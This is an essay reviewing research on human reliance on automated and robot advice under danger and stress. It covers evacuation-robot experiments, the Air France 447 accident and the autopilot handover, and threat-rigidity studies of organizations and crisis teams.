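These experiments show high compliance during an alarm, but they do not show that the alarm caused it. Testing that would have required the same robot to point to the same back exit at the end of an uneventful visit. If 95% of people had followed it then too, the alarm would have made no difference. Participants did follow the robot to the conference room before the alarm, but they were not choosing between the robot and a route they already knew.

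*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments that come closest to providing a calm comparison. Participants had to find the exit of a virtual maze and chose beforehand whether to have a robot guide them. They chose again before a second maze, where the robot performed as it had in the first. In one experiment, 106 people stood to lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the other, 129 people imagined an emergency in which they would die if they did not get out in time.

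| Choice | Bonus at stake | Imagined life at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the robot in the first maze | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Used it again after it had guided them well | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Used it again after it had failed | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

The imagined emergency made people less willing to use an unknown robot, and many said this was because they did not want to trust a machine with their survival. It also seems to have made them better at telling a good robot from a bad one. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′), calculated from the shares who kept using the good robot and the bad one, was about 0.4 with a bonus at stake and 1.8 with an imagined life at stake.

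The comparison is imperfect because Robinette and colleagues ran the two experiments separately, with different-looking robots and different examples of how earlier users had fared. The emergency was also only text and a timer on a screen. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that emergencies make people follow machines blindly.

A later online version closely resembled the staged fire. A robot travelled to a meeting room in a simulated office, sometimes getting lost on the way. An emergency followed, and the robot offered to lead the participant out. Wagner and colleagues report that far fewer people accepted its help if it had got lost. The physical experiment was meant to recreate this one but produced the opposite result.

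The difference may have arisen because the online program asked people whether they wanted the robot's help, which made the option of going alone obvious, whereas people in a smoky hallway with a robot waving its arms had to think of that option themselves. The computer screen probably wasn't the cause, since the virtual-reality replication matched its physical original.

### Checking at 70 metres

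In the height experiment, at Humboldt University in Berlin, 65 people wore virtual-reality headsets and played operators repairing a transmitter on another planet. A capsule carried them to each fault, half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, and they had to walk out along a ramp to fix it. First they diagnosed the atmosphere, because six of the seven possible conditions would damage the ramp unless they gave it the right protective coating. If they chose the wrong one, the ramp began to crack, and anyone who did not get back in time fell for a second and a half before the picture faded to white.

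A computer helped with the diagnosis. For 31 people, it narrowed the six harmful conditions to three, and they had to read the instruments to find out which one was present. For the other 34, it named the exact condition and the coating to use, so they could have accepted its answer without opening any readings. The computer was never wrong. The researchers told everyone that it was very reliable but that they should always verify its answers for their own safety.

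Everyone alternated between the two heights in blocks of four repairs. People whose aid gave a full diagnosis opened a larger share of the necessary readings at 70 metres than at half a metre. They also spent longer on each repair, averaging 42.6 seconds at 70 metres and 38.7 near the ground. Their checking declined over the experiment, but much less at 70 metres than near the ground. People whose aid only narrowed the options checked about equally at both heights, presumably because they could not finish the repair without checking.

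Even at 70 metres, people with the full diagnosis checked less than those with the partial one. People said they trusted the aid more as they used it, but their trust was about the same at both heights.

The aid never made a mistake, so there were no errors for people to catch by checking more. The share of correct diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two heights, so the additional four seconds per repair brought no measurable improvement. People who check more should catch more errors, but frightened people might misunderstand the readings they open, and this experiment cannot show whether they do.

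The sample also underrepresents the least careful and the most frightened people. The researchers removed three participants who never checked the aid at any height. These participants showed no effect of height, so leaving them out makes the average effect look somewhat larger. The researchers also excluded one person with a severe fear of heights, and another quit when they first saw the drop. The remaining participants found 70 metres riskier than half a metre, but their sense of risk faded over the session. A crew that faces the same danger every day might also lose the extra caution.

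The results from Berlin and Georgia Tech conflict less than they seem to, because the Georgia Tech researchers recorded whether people followed the advice, while the Berlin researchers recorded whether people checked it. The aid in Berlin was always right, so every correct diagnosis agreed with it, and people agreed with it about equally often at both heights. Danger therefore increased cross-checking without reducing reliance. Someone in the smoky hallway could also have studied the exit sign and then followed the robot.

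### Smaller studies of risk

Other experiments have made mistakes more serious, usually through a story or an inconvenience. Perkins and colleagues (2010) asked people to plan a route with an automated aid and told some of them about hazards on the road. Those people relied on the aid less. Lyons and Stokes (2012) had people choose military routes with advice from both an automated tool and a human. Participants relied more on the tool when the risk of attack was higher.

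The second result does not necessarily show that danger makes people favor machine advice. In the high-risk condition, the human adviser always recommended a route that contradicted the record of past attacks, and gave no reason for it. Participants who had checked that record would have rejected the human's advice whatever they thought of the machine.

Sato and colleagues (2020) told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. The threat had no overall effect on performance, attention or trust, though the threatened group reported slightly more trust when workload was high. Chancey and colleagues (2017) threatened people with a longer session for no extra pay. Trust helped explain how far people complied with the automation, but only when they faced that threat.

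Chancey's finding may explain some of the weak links between trust and reliance described earlier. People can follow a machine they distrust when a mistake would have no consequences for them. But the Berlin experiment shows that stakes can change behaviour while average trust stays the same, so danger cannot affect checking only through trust.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues studied decisions that put other people in danger. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians using uncertain visual evidence and a robot's advice. The advice was random, but about two-thirds of participants let the robot change their minds when it disagreed, according to a UC Merced press release, *Study* (2024). The two experiments varied the robot's body and appearance but not the stakes, so they cannot show whether people would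 have resisted the advice more if the stakes had been lower.

### Social stress before AI advice

A few researchers have induced stress before offering AI advice. This separates the bodily and mental response from the danger, because a wrong choice does no harm. McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, used the stressful speech and arithmetic test described earlier, and offered some participants money for performing well. Participants then learned patterns with advice from two AI partners, one much more reliable than the other, which alternated every ten rounds.

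Stress and money both affected reliance on the reliable partner, money more strongly, but had little or no effect on reliance on the unreliable one. People took longer to reject the reliable partner's advice than to accept it, and took longest when both stressed and motivated by money. McGuire and Bernkopf read this as a sign of more deliberate thought. Stressed people do not always decide hastily, at least when they have a reason to care and no urgent deadline.

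In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) asked 36 people to read about a Covid-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. The scenarios were mild, moderate or severe, with 12 people assigned to each. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, saw an AI's recommendation, and could change their answer. The severe group trusted the AI less, rating it 3.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 in the mild group. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's recommendation.

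The gap between the two scenarios was largest when participants chose supplies for a group. When the AI disagreed with them, people with the severe scenario switched 55% of the time and people with the mild one 30%. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −4 to 54 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero or very large. In interviews, six of the severely stressed participants said they were more open to the AI's advice when other people's needs were involved, because they thought it would know those needs better. Yang and colleagues concede that reading and imagining a scenario is a weak way of inducing stress. The questions also had no right answers, so nobody can tell whether switching made the choices worse.

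### Where the danger comes from

One hypothesis that could reconcile most of these results is that danger makes people check advice more when the danger comes from acting on bad advice, and less when it comes from delay. In either case, checking can help only if people have a way to check the advice and know of something else to do if it is wrong.

A simple inequality makes this more precise. Checking is worthwhile when

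w × s × L > r × t + e

Here w is the chance that the advice is wrong, s is the chance that a check reveals the error and lets the person act better, and L is the harm from acting on wrong advice. On the other side, r is the harm added by each second of delay, t is the check's length in seconds, and e is the effort it requires. These are the values as the person sees them, and people may respond to them without calculating anything.

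Suppose that w is 0.05, s is 0.8 and e is 1. If a fall from 70 metres counts as 100 units of harm, a check is worth 4 units and takes only 1 unit of effort, because waiting in the capsule is harmless. If a fall from half a metre counts as 5 units, the same check is worth 0.2 units, which is less than the effort it takes. In a fire, wrong advice might also cause 100 units of harm, but a person might believe that each second of delay adds 0.5 units. A 20-second check would then add 10 units of harm and take 1 unit of effort. That is more than the 4 units the check is worth, so it would be better to leave at once.

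If the fire becomes twice as dangerous in both respects, checking gains 8 units and loses 21, so the decision does not change. On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether danger in general increases or reduces checking. If people know of no other way out, s is zero and checking is pointless however great the danger is.

| Experiment | Harm from wrong advice | Harm from delay | Known alternative | Result |
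| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged fire | Unclear | Likely, if the fire seemed real | The way in, which many overlooked | Nearly everyone followed |
| Virtual height | A fall | None | Their own diagnosis, after practice | More checking at 70 metres |
| Online emergency maze | Failure to escape | None while choosing | Searching alone | Fewer people used the robot |

The Patriot crews had reason to fear both kinds of harm and little independent evidence to check, so the hypothesis would not predict much checking in their case.

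Experiments with crowds support the point about alternatives by showing that an alarm does not always make people follow a robot when they can see another option. In a simulated emergency in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people could follow a robot or join groups running towards a different exit, and most joined the crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow the robot against the crowd if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites a physical experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

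Some evidence counts against the hypothesis. Four of the six people whom the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in only minutes earlier. In one virtual-reality study from Holbrook's laboratory, over half the participants delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*. They were waiting anyway, so they cannot have skipped a check to save time. Deference to the robot, or a belief that it knew more than they did, better explains their behaviour.

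The hypothesis was also formed after the results were known. With three conditions and only a handful of experiments, it is easy to find a combination that fits. The experiments differ in other ways that could matter just as much. The Berlin researchers, for example, trained people to make the diagnosis themselves and told them to verify the aid's advice, whereas the people in the staged fire had no such preparation.

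### An experiment that could decide

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a design in which participants tour virtual university buildings with a robot. The robot tells them that they can roam freely and leave by any visible exit. In the second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. The robot then either gives a series of bad recommendations or says that it will power down. The power-down condition shows where people would go without advice, but every participant faces the attack, so the design cannot show whether danger changes their response to the robot.

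A fuller test could add a calm condition and separate the two kinds of danger. Participants would explore a virtual building with a robot that is usually right but sometimes wrong. Later, at a fork in a corridor, it would recommend a route, correctly for half of them and wrongly for the rest. A plan on the wall would show the safe route and take about five seconds to read. The robot, building, plan and instructions would be the same for everyone, and only the situation would differ:

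- **Calm:** the visit is over and the participant simply has to leave.
- **Danger from bad advice:** the wrong corridor ends at a collapsed floor, but the participant can wait at the fork in complete safety.
- **Danger from delay:** smoke thickens by the second, but both corridors lead out and the wrong one is only a few steps longer.

In each situation, half the participants would already have walked out of the building by another route on their own. The researchers would record who read the plan and how often people followed right and wrong advice.

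If the hypothesis is right, more people will read the plan when bad advice is dangerous, and fewer when delay is dangerous, than in the calm condition. Reading the plan should also protect people from wrong advice more if they already know another way out. If both kinds of danger made people follow the robot more and read the plan less, the hypothesis would be wrong, and the alarm itself would be a more likely cause of the compliance at Georgia Tech.

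The test would need far more people than the earlier experiments had. An alarm can surprise each participant only once, so each would supply a single decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 80% in the share of people who follow the advice, the researchers would need about 75 people in each group, whereas the main Georgia Tech experiment had 13.

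## Air France Flight 447 and taking over when automation fails, 2009

In most of the danger experiments, the robots and computers gave advice throughout. Other aids stop working just as conditions become difficult, and the people supervising them have to take over. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

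Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011, and the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

### How the aircraft lost its speed readings

An A330 calculates its airspeed from the difference between two pressures. Tubes called Pitot probes measure the total pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the static pressure of the air around the aircraft. The larger the difference, the higher the calculated speed. If ice crystals clog a probe, the pressure inside it falls towards the static pressure, so the calculated speed drops even though the aircraft is flying as fast as before. In an example from the BEA, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show 97 knots, and its altimeter would read about 300 feet too low.

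The aircraft had three probes feeding three separate computers, so the system could discard one reading that disagreed with the other two. This protects against a single faulty probe, but all three probes were exposed to the same ice crystals. The Patriot batteries that reported the same nonexistent missile may have had a similar problem.

When ice made the speed readings inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which manages engine power. The aircraft also became harder to fly because of a change in its control law, the set of rules that converts a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under the "normal law", an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. A stall is a loss of lift that occurs when the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Under the "alternate law" that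 took over, the aircraft could stall, and it responded to sideways stick movements in a way the pilots were not used to.

The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest. The copilot at the controls had 807 hours of experience on this type of aircraft. The other copilot, whose job was to monitor, had 4,479.

### From disconnection to impact

| Seconds after disconnection | Event |
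| --- | --- |
| 0 | The aircraft rolls to the right. The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 5 to 8 | The stall warning sounds twice, each time for less than a second. |
| 11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 20 to 40 | The aircraft climbs rapidly. The monitoring pilot asks several times for a descent. |
| 44 | The nose is down to about 6 degrees and the roll is under control. |
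| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full power and pulls the nose up. |
| About 60 | All the speed displays are correct again and agree on 185 knots. |
| 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose still 16 degrees up. |

The climb used up the aircraft's speed. If engine power exactly balanced air resistance, an aircraft that starts at speed v₁ and climbs a height h would end up at

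v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An A330 in conditions like these moves through the air at about 460 knots. A climb of 3,000 feet, roughly what Flight 447 made, would reduce that to about 380. The real loss was greater because the engines were not producing enough thrust even for level flight when the climb began. As an aircraft slows down, its wings need a steeper angle of attack to hold it up, until they stall.

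The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its height and pitch changed little. Pilots had to correct the roll, but almost any gentle handling would have kept the aircraft out of a stall while the ice cleared.

Once the aircraft had stalled, the stall warning became misleading. Its designers had made it stop whenever all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the angle-of-attack sensors are unreliable in such slow airflow. In the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speeds rose and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped. A pilot who took the alarm as a sign of a mistake would have concluded that lowering the nose was wrong and raising it was right. But the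 BEA thinks that by then only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex response to a sudden, intense event, while surprise is the discovery that events do not fit one's understanding. The news service Inside Science relates this distinction to Flight 447 and notes that turbulence in a storm can startle pilots without surprising them, whereas a sudden loss of the autopilot can do both.

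In *Keep Calm and Reframe*, Landman, Groen and colleagues call a person's understanding of a situation a "frame". Surprise naturally prompts people to adjust their frame, but stress can severely impair this. The startle reflex lasts only seconds. Building a new frame takes longer, because a person has to notice what doesn't fit, recall other explanations and look for evidence to distinguish between them. This requires attention, which stress has reduced. According to *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, attention narrows to cues that might confirm the wrong frame. The person then understands even less, which is likely to add to the stress, so the confusion can last for minutes.

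The BEA's analysis fits this division fairly well. The BEA attributes the excessive size of the first nose-up input to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice at high altitude. It finds the persistence of the input much harder to explain. Before the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying had wanted to climb out of the clouds, and he may have carried out that plan more or less consciously. Alternatively, the effort of controlling the roll may have left him no attention for pitch.

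Another possible explanation is that the pilot flying believed the aircraft was too fast, in which case raising the nose and cutting the power would have been reasonable. Almost a minute into the long stall warning, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and pulled the power back to idle. Several cues supported this interpretation. The air was noisy, and the vibration of a stall can feel like the vibration pilots associate with excessive speed. One cockpit message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. An arrow on the speed display probably indicated acceleration for a few seconds, because the reading had just jumped back up as the ice cleared.

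Nobody measured the pilots' stress, and Landman and colleagues developed their model after the accident, so its fit with the case does not test it. Experimental evidence comes from *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013), in which 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies that pilots regularly practise: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the form familiar from training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected one were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. Since the same pilots did both, a simple lack of skill cannot explain the difference. They knew the right responses but were worse at recognizing when an unexpected emergency called for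 them.

### The flight director

One part of the accident does concern automated advice, which came from the flight director. This system displays a horizontal green bar that shows pilots whether to raise or lower the nose, and a vertical green bar that shows which way to bank. Pilots can follow the bars or ignore them.

The flight director's bars vanished three seconds after the autopilot disconnected, because the computers no longer had enough consistent speed readings to calculate them. The crew had not switched the flight director off, so the bars came back automatically whenever two readings agreed. They returned six times and were visible for about 75 of the remaining 260 seconds.

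The guidance from the flight director bars had also changed. Before the failure, the bars had guided the pilots to stay at 35,000 feet. After the bars reappeared for the second time, they guided the pilots to climb at a fixed rate, first 6,000 feet per minute and later 1,400. A line of text on the display gave the new mode, but neither pilot read it out. The aircraft was already climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute when the bars adopted that target, so the automated advice was probably based on the pilot's own mistake.

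The BEA recalculated the bars' positions and compared them with the pilot's inputs. The bars were visible for 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning. During that time the aircraft's nose stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. The BEA considers it likely that the pilot was trying to follow the bar, perhaps believing that it would maintain the cruising altitude. The pilot may also have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the procedure for a stall warning just after take-off. The bars called for a similar angle, so the two would have seemed to confirm each other.

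The flight director cannot explain the whole accident. The pilot began pulling up as the autopilot disconnected, before the flight director's bars had given any wrong guidance, and held the nose up for about 30 seconds after the bars had vanished again. Following the bars was probably a commission error, but it prolonged a mistake the pilot was already making.

The stall warning was also automated, and it was correct. Telling the pilots to trust automation less would not have helped, because they relied too much on the flight director bars and too little on this warning. The BEA suggests several reasons why the bars may have had more influence. They were green and in the centre of the display, and the pilots could have taken their return as a sign that they were valid again. The stall warning was mainly a sound, and people under heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear.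 A different alarm had also been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began.

The pilots could have cross-checked, but none of them called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. It required them to switch off the flight director and set a known pitch and engine power, neither of which depends on the Pitot probes.

### When the aid withdraws

In the first seconds after the autopilot disconnected, Flight 447's pilots had to fly the aircraft and work out what had failed, with less time and information than the automation had needed to operate. At that point they had no automated answer to accept or reject, whereas a Patriot operator or luggage screener who accepts a wrong label has failed to correct the machine's answer.

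The alarms made taking over harder because they drew attention to the autopilot's disconnection, which the pilots noticed before the false speeds that had caused it. The flight computers had a function for detecting several blocked probes at once, and it worked, but the crew saw only its consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change of control law. The monitoring pilot read these messages out in a disorganized way and for a while didn't notice that the aircraft was climbing. People who are only supervising an autopilot may also have little idea what it is doing from moment to moment, as in the monitoring experiments described earlier.

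Other crews coped with the same failure. The BEA studied 13 flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all 13. Four crews did not recognize that their speed readings were unreliable, and the BEA found no sign that any crew applied the correct procedure. Yet all the aircraft stayed within safe limits and, apart from a few deliberate descents, within about 1,000 feet of their cruising altitude.

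These crews mostly kept the aircraft steady, which gave the probes time to clear. Failing to understand the situation was therefore common but not enough to cause a crash. But 13 safe flights do not prove that the risk was small. Even if one crew in five lost control, 13 flights in a row would end safely about 5% of the time.

Researchers studying automated cars measure how quickly drivers take over separately from how well they do it. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing another task that required looking away from the road. Surprise may cause some of the delay, which would explain why drivers were faster after an earlier takeover,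 but practice could also explain this.

People can take over from automation quickly and still do it badly. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided faster but generally took over less well. The pilot flying Flight 447 took the controls almost immediately, so the takeover would count as a success if speed were the only measure. The comparison with cars is limited because a confused pilot can't stop the aircraft in flight, as a driver can often stop a car.

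### Skill, design and coordination

Loss of hand-flying skill may explain less of the accident than some people think. The BEA reported that neither copilot had practised hand-flying at high altitude, and that their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, with a warning they were expecting. But general hand-flying skill may be fairly durable. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position and recognizing instrument failures. Flight 447's crew made crude control inputs at first, but they also had trouble with diagnosis, both in working out which instruments had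 failed and in recognizing the stall.

Cockpit design is a stronger explanation. A message that the speeds were unreliable could have helped the crew understand the problem within seconds. The flight director bars should arguably have stayed off until a pilot switched them back on, and the stall warning should not have stopped during a stall. The A330 also gave the pilots few physical clues about what was happening. Neither could easily see how the other was moving the stick, and under the alternate law pilots don't have to pull harder as the aircraft slows, as they would in a conventional aircraft. Still, the crews on the 13 other flights had broadly the same cockpit.

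The third rival explanation is poor coordination. The captain left without telling both copilots together who was in charge, and had implicitly chosen the less experienced one. After the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring pilot informally took the lead. He noticed the climb but gave only vague instructions, such as to descend, with no target for pitch or altitude. The pilot flying never explained why he was making nose-up inputs. At one point the monitoring pilot took over the controls, and the pilot flying took them back almost at once without saying so. A colleague can independently check a pilot's actions only if each knows what the other is trying to do.

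These explanations are compatible with startle and surprise, and partly depend on them. A confusing display makes it harder to form a new understanding of the situation, and stress makes it harder to explain one's intentions. The recordings cannot show how much each factor contributed. The strongest evidence that surprise played a large role is Casner's experiment with expected and unexpected emergencies, but it did not test this failure or this cockpit.

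French courts have disagreed about who was to blame. In 2023, a lower court found "imprudence" by Airbus and Air France but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". According to the trade magazine Airways, the court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate training. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court.

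The appeal court's verdict is consistent with the psychological explanation, because a company can be responsible for putting pilots in a situation that would confuse most people. According to the BEA, Air France, Airbus and the authorities knew that probes could ice up, but they regarded the risk as under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path in the earlier incidents. They had not noticed that crews were getting through these incidents without using the procedure.

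## How organizations change under threat: the threat-rigidity studies

On Flight 447, the people who misread the instruments were also flying the aircraft, but in a larger organization several people may have a chance to check automated advice before anyone acts on it. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that threatened organizations take in less information, centralize control and fall back on familiar responses. If this threat-rigidity hypothesis is right, a threatened organization loses some of its checks just when mistakes are most harmful.

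### Why a threat might make an organization rigid

Staw and colleagues drew on older research on individuals under stress, on conformity in groups, and on organizations in crisis, and collected no new data. They argued that threats have similar effects at all three levels. For individuals, the effect is the attentional narrowing described earlier.

*Threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), a set of study notes on the threat-rigidity article, describes how organizations respond to threat. Communication channels become overloaded, so people simplify what they pass on and rely more on what they already know. Senior managers take over decisions, make procedures more formal and cut costs. Groups trying to reach agreement also play down dissenting views. The few people making decisions then have only simplified information and are likely to choose a response they have used before.

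*Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) gives the example of an army company in Iraq whose commanders mistook a large ambush for a small hit-and-run attack. They interpreted conflicting reports to fit their first theory, ordered a reaction force to drive straight into the ambush and turned down valuable help from their battalion.

Rigidity can also help when the threat is familiar. Suppose a hospital has an outbreak of a stomach virus that it has handled many times. It saves time by putting one doctor in charge and isolating everyone with symptoms, as usual. The same plan would fail against a new virus that people spread before they have symptoms, and a nurse who noticed this might struggle to get the doctor's attention. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* reports that Staw and colleagues therefore thought rigidity could make an organization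 more likely to survive or to fail.

They also predicted that some threats would have the opposite effect. A group that blames an outside threat and expects to win should unite behind its leaders. In a group that blames its own failings or expects to lose, dissent should grow and control should loosen. The hypothesis's prediction therefore depends on what a group believes about the threat. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments. It called for more work on which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

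### Do leaders under stress listen less?

Kamphuis cites a 1985 management simulation by Gladstein and Reilly as evidence that threat restricts information, and a 1989 experiment by Argote and colleagues as evidence that threat centralizes control. Kamphuis notes that people behave realistically in management simulations, but that researchers have little control over what happens in them.

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, used a much simpler task to test the claim about control. They asked 78 male students at a US Navy technical school to judge which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. On each of 25 slides, students made a choice, saw their partner's choice and then made a final one. The partner was a person on videotape, introduced as either Lieutenant Webster, who outranked the students, or Seaman Webster, who ranked below them. To induce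 stress, the researchers told some students that only their own final score would count for the team and that a little tear gas would enter the room, though they never released any.

The table shows how often students switched to their partner's choice when the two disagreed.

| Student's rank | No stress | Acute stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the partner's | 43.0% | 58.9% |
| Above the partner's | 26.7% | 40.5% |

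Under stress, the higher-ranking students listened more, and the increase was almost as large as among the lower-ranking students. If stress centralized authority, the higher-ranking students should have listened less.

Some earlier experiments had similar results. Driskell and Salas describe one by Lanzetta in which members of stressed four-person groups asked for each other's opinions more and competed less for leadership. But in another, by Hamblin, groups were more likely to accept their leader's suggestions during periods of stress. The two results are compatible because leaders and followers can both become more willing to listen.

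The slides had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether listening more improved decisions. Driskell and Salas also acknowledge that large organizations may still centralize, because the head of one can rely on a few trusted subordinates and ignore everyone else, while the leader of a small team has few people to ask.

### Teams who expected to lose oxygen

Kamphuis tested the hypothesis on a task that required teamwork. Twenty-six three-person teams of civilians planned the evacuation of a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, another logistics, and the third led the operation. Each had knowledge that the others lacked, and messages kept arriving about roads, weather and enemy activity. Half the teams worked in a climate chamber, believing that the oxygen might fall to the level at an altitude of 6,000 metres. A physician had warned them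 about side effects such as vomiting and fainting, but the oxygen level never changed.

The table gives the differences between threatened and unthreatened teams in standard deviations, a measure of how much teams normally vary.

| Measure | Effect of threat |
| --- | --- |
| Relevant but "hidden" messages opened | 0.72 lower |
| Members' sense of having an overview | 1.03 lower |
| Leader's control, as members rated it | 1.17 higher |
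| Leader's openness to participation, as members rated it | 0.76 lower |
| Deliberation in e-mails | 1.05 lower |
| Sending information to the right teammate | 0.90 lower |
| Forwarding messages a teammate had missed | 0.71 lower |
| Errors in the evacuation plan | 2.06 higher |

If errors follow a bell curve, the average threatened team made more errors than about 98% of unthreatened teams. But with only 13 teams in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 3 standard deviations.

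Some of the smaller effects are less secure because the reported significance levels come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, the results for opening messages, openness to participation and forwarding messages would miss the usual 5% threshold. The number of messages opened is the most direct measure of how much information teams took in.

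The experiment supports the claims about information and control, but it did not test whether threat makes people fall back on familiar responses, because the civilians probably had no familiar way of planning a military evacuation. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* reports a test with whole organizations, in which threats had the predicted effects on their actions but opportunities did not.

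The two experiments seem to disagree about leaders. A likely reason is that Driskell and Salas displayed the partner's answer automatically, whereas Kamphuis's leaders had to spend time reading e-mails and discussing the plan. People under threat may readily accept an opinion they are shown but put less effort into seeking other opinions. If so, they could rely more on a decision aid that displays its answer automatically and less on colleagues they have to ask. This is an inference, since neither experiment included a decision aid.

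### From rigidity to automated advice

The link between threat rigidity and reliance on automated advice is still mostly inferred. Suppose an emergency control centre normally receives a machine's estimate of flood damage along with calls from local officials, photographs and engineers' reports. As the calls increase, staff stop reading most of the reports and ask for a summary. Senior managers then take over decisions that district staff used to make. The machine's estimate is easy to summarize, so it may become the only information the managers see. District staff who know that a bridge has collapsed may no longer be involved in the decision.

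The numbers of people and sources affect the risk in different ways. Suppose that n people consider a piece of wrong advice. If the evidence against it reaches them, each has an independent chance q of catching the mistake. Let s be the chance that their shared summary leaves that evidence out. The chance that nobody catches the mistake is

s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.3, the results are:

| People who consider the advice | Evidence always included | Evidence left out half the time |
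| --- | --- | --- |
| Five | 17% | 58% |
| Two | 49% | 75% |

Adding people cannot bring the last column below 50%, because they would all read the same summary. The formula also assumes that people judge independently. If they feel pressure to agree with their leader, five people may do little better than one.

Centralization can also add a check. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force required its own approval for every launch, so someone outside the battery had to review each case, which slowed the decision somewhat. Whether centralization weakens checking depends on whether the centre has its own evidence and whether local staff can still influence the decision.

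Threat rigidity predicts that people under threat will stick to their habits or first beliefs. This could raise or lower their reliance on automated advice, depending on whether the advice agrees with those habits or beliefs. A Patriot crew that had learned to trust its system would probably follow it under threat. The commanders in Iraq, who explained away reports of a large ambush, might have dismissed a machine's warning too.

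### Crisis teams with an incomplete dataset

Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022) observed part of this process in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, although their participants used spreadsheets and maps rather than automated advice. The 24 participants, 21 of them experienced in crisis work, responded to a fictional epidemic based on Ebola data. Analysts in three groups had two and a half hours to prepare information. Decision-makers then joined them for an hour to choose where to put treatment centres.

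The researchers split the data so that no analyst could see the whole outbreak alone. In one country, the worst-hit district had 310 cases over four months, but each analyst's file included only one month of that district's cases. One file showed five cases there, fewer than in any other district.

All three groups of analysts noticed that their files differed, but none combined them successfully. Each group based its maps and tables on one member's data. Nobody noticed that only one person in each group had figures on hospital beds. The analysts described the data's problems when decision-makers asked about its quality, but one decision-maker said "indecision kills", and the groups still used the data to place the treatment centres.

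Participants could then request more datasets from five that supported their choice of priority district and five that contradicted it. On average, the 17 people in the analysis asked for 2.9 supporting datasets and 1.8 contradicting ones.

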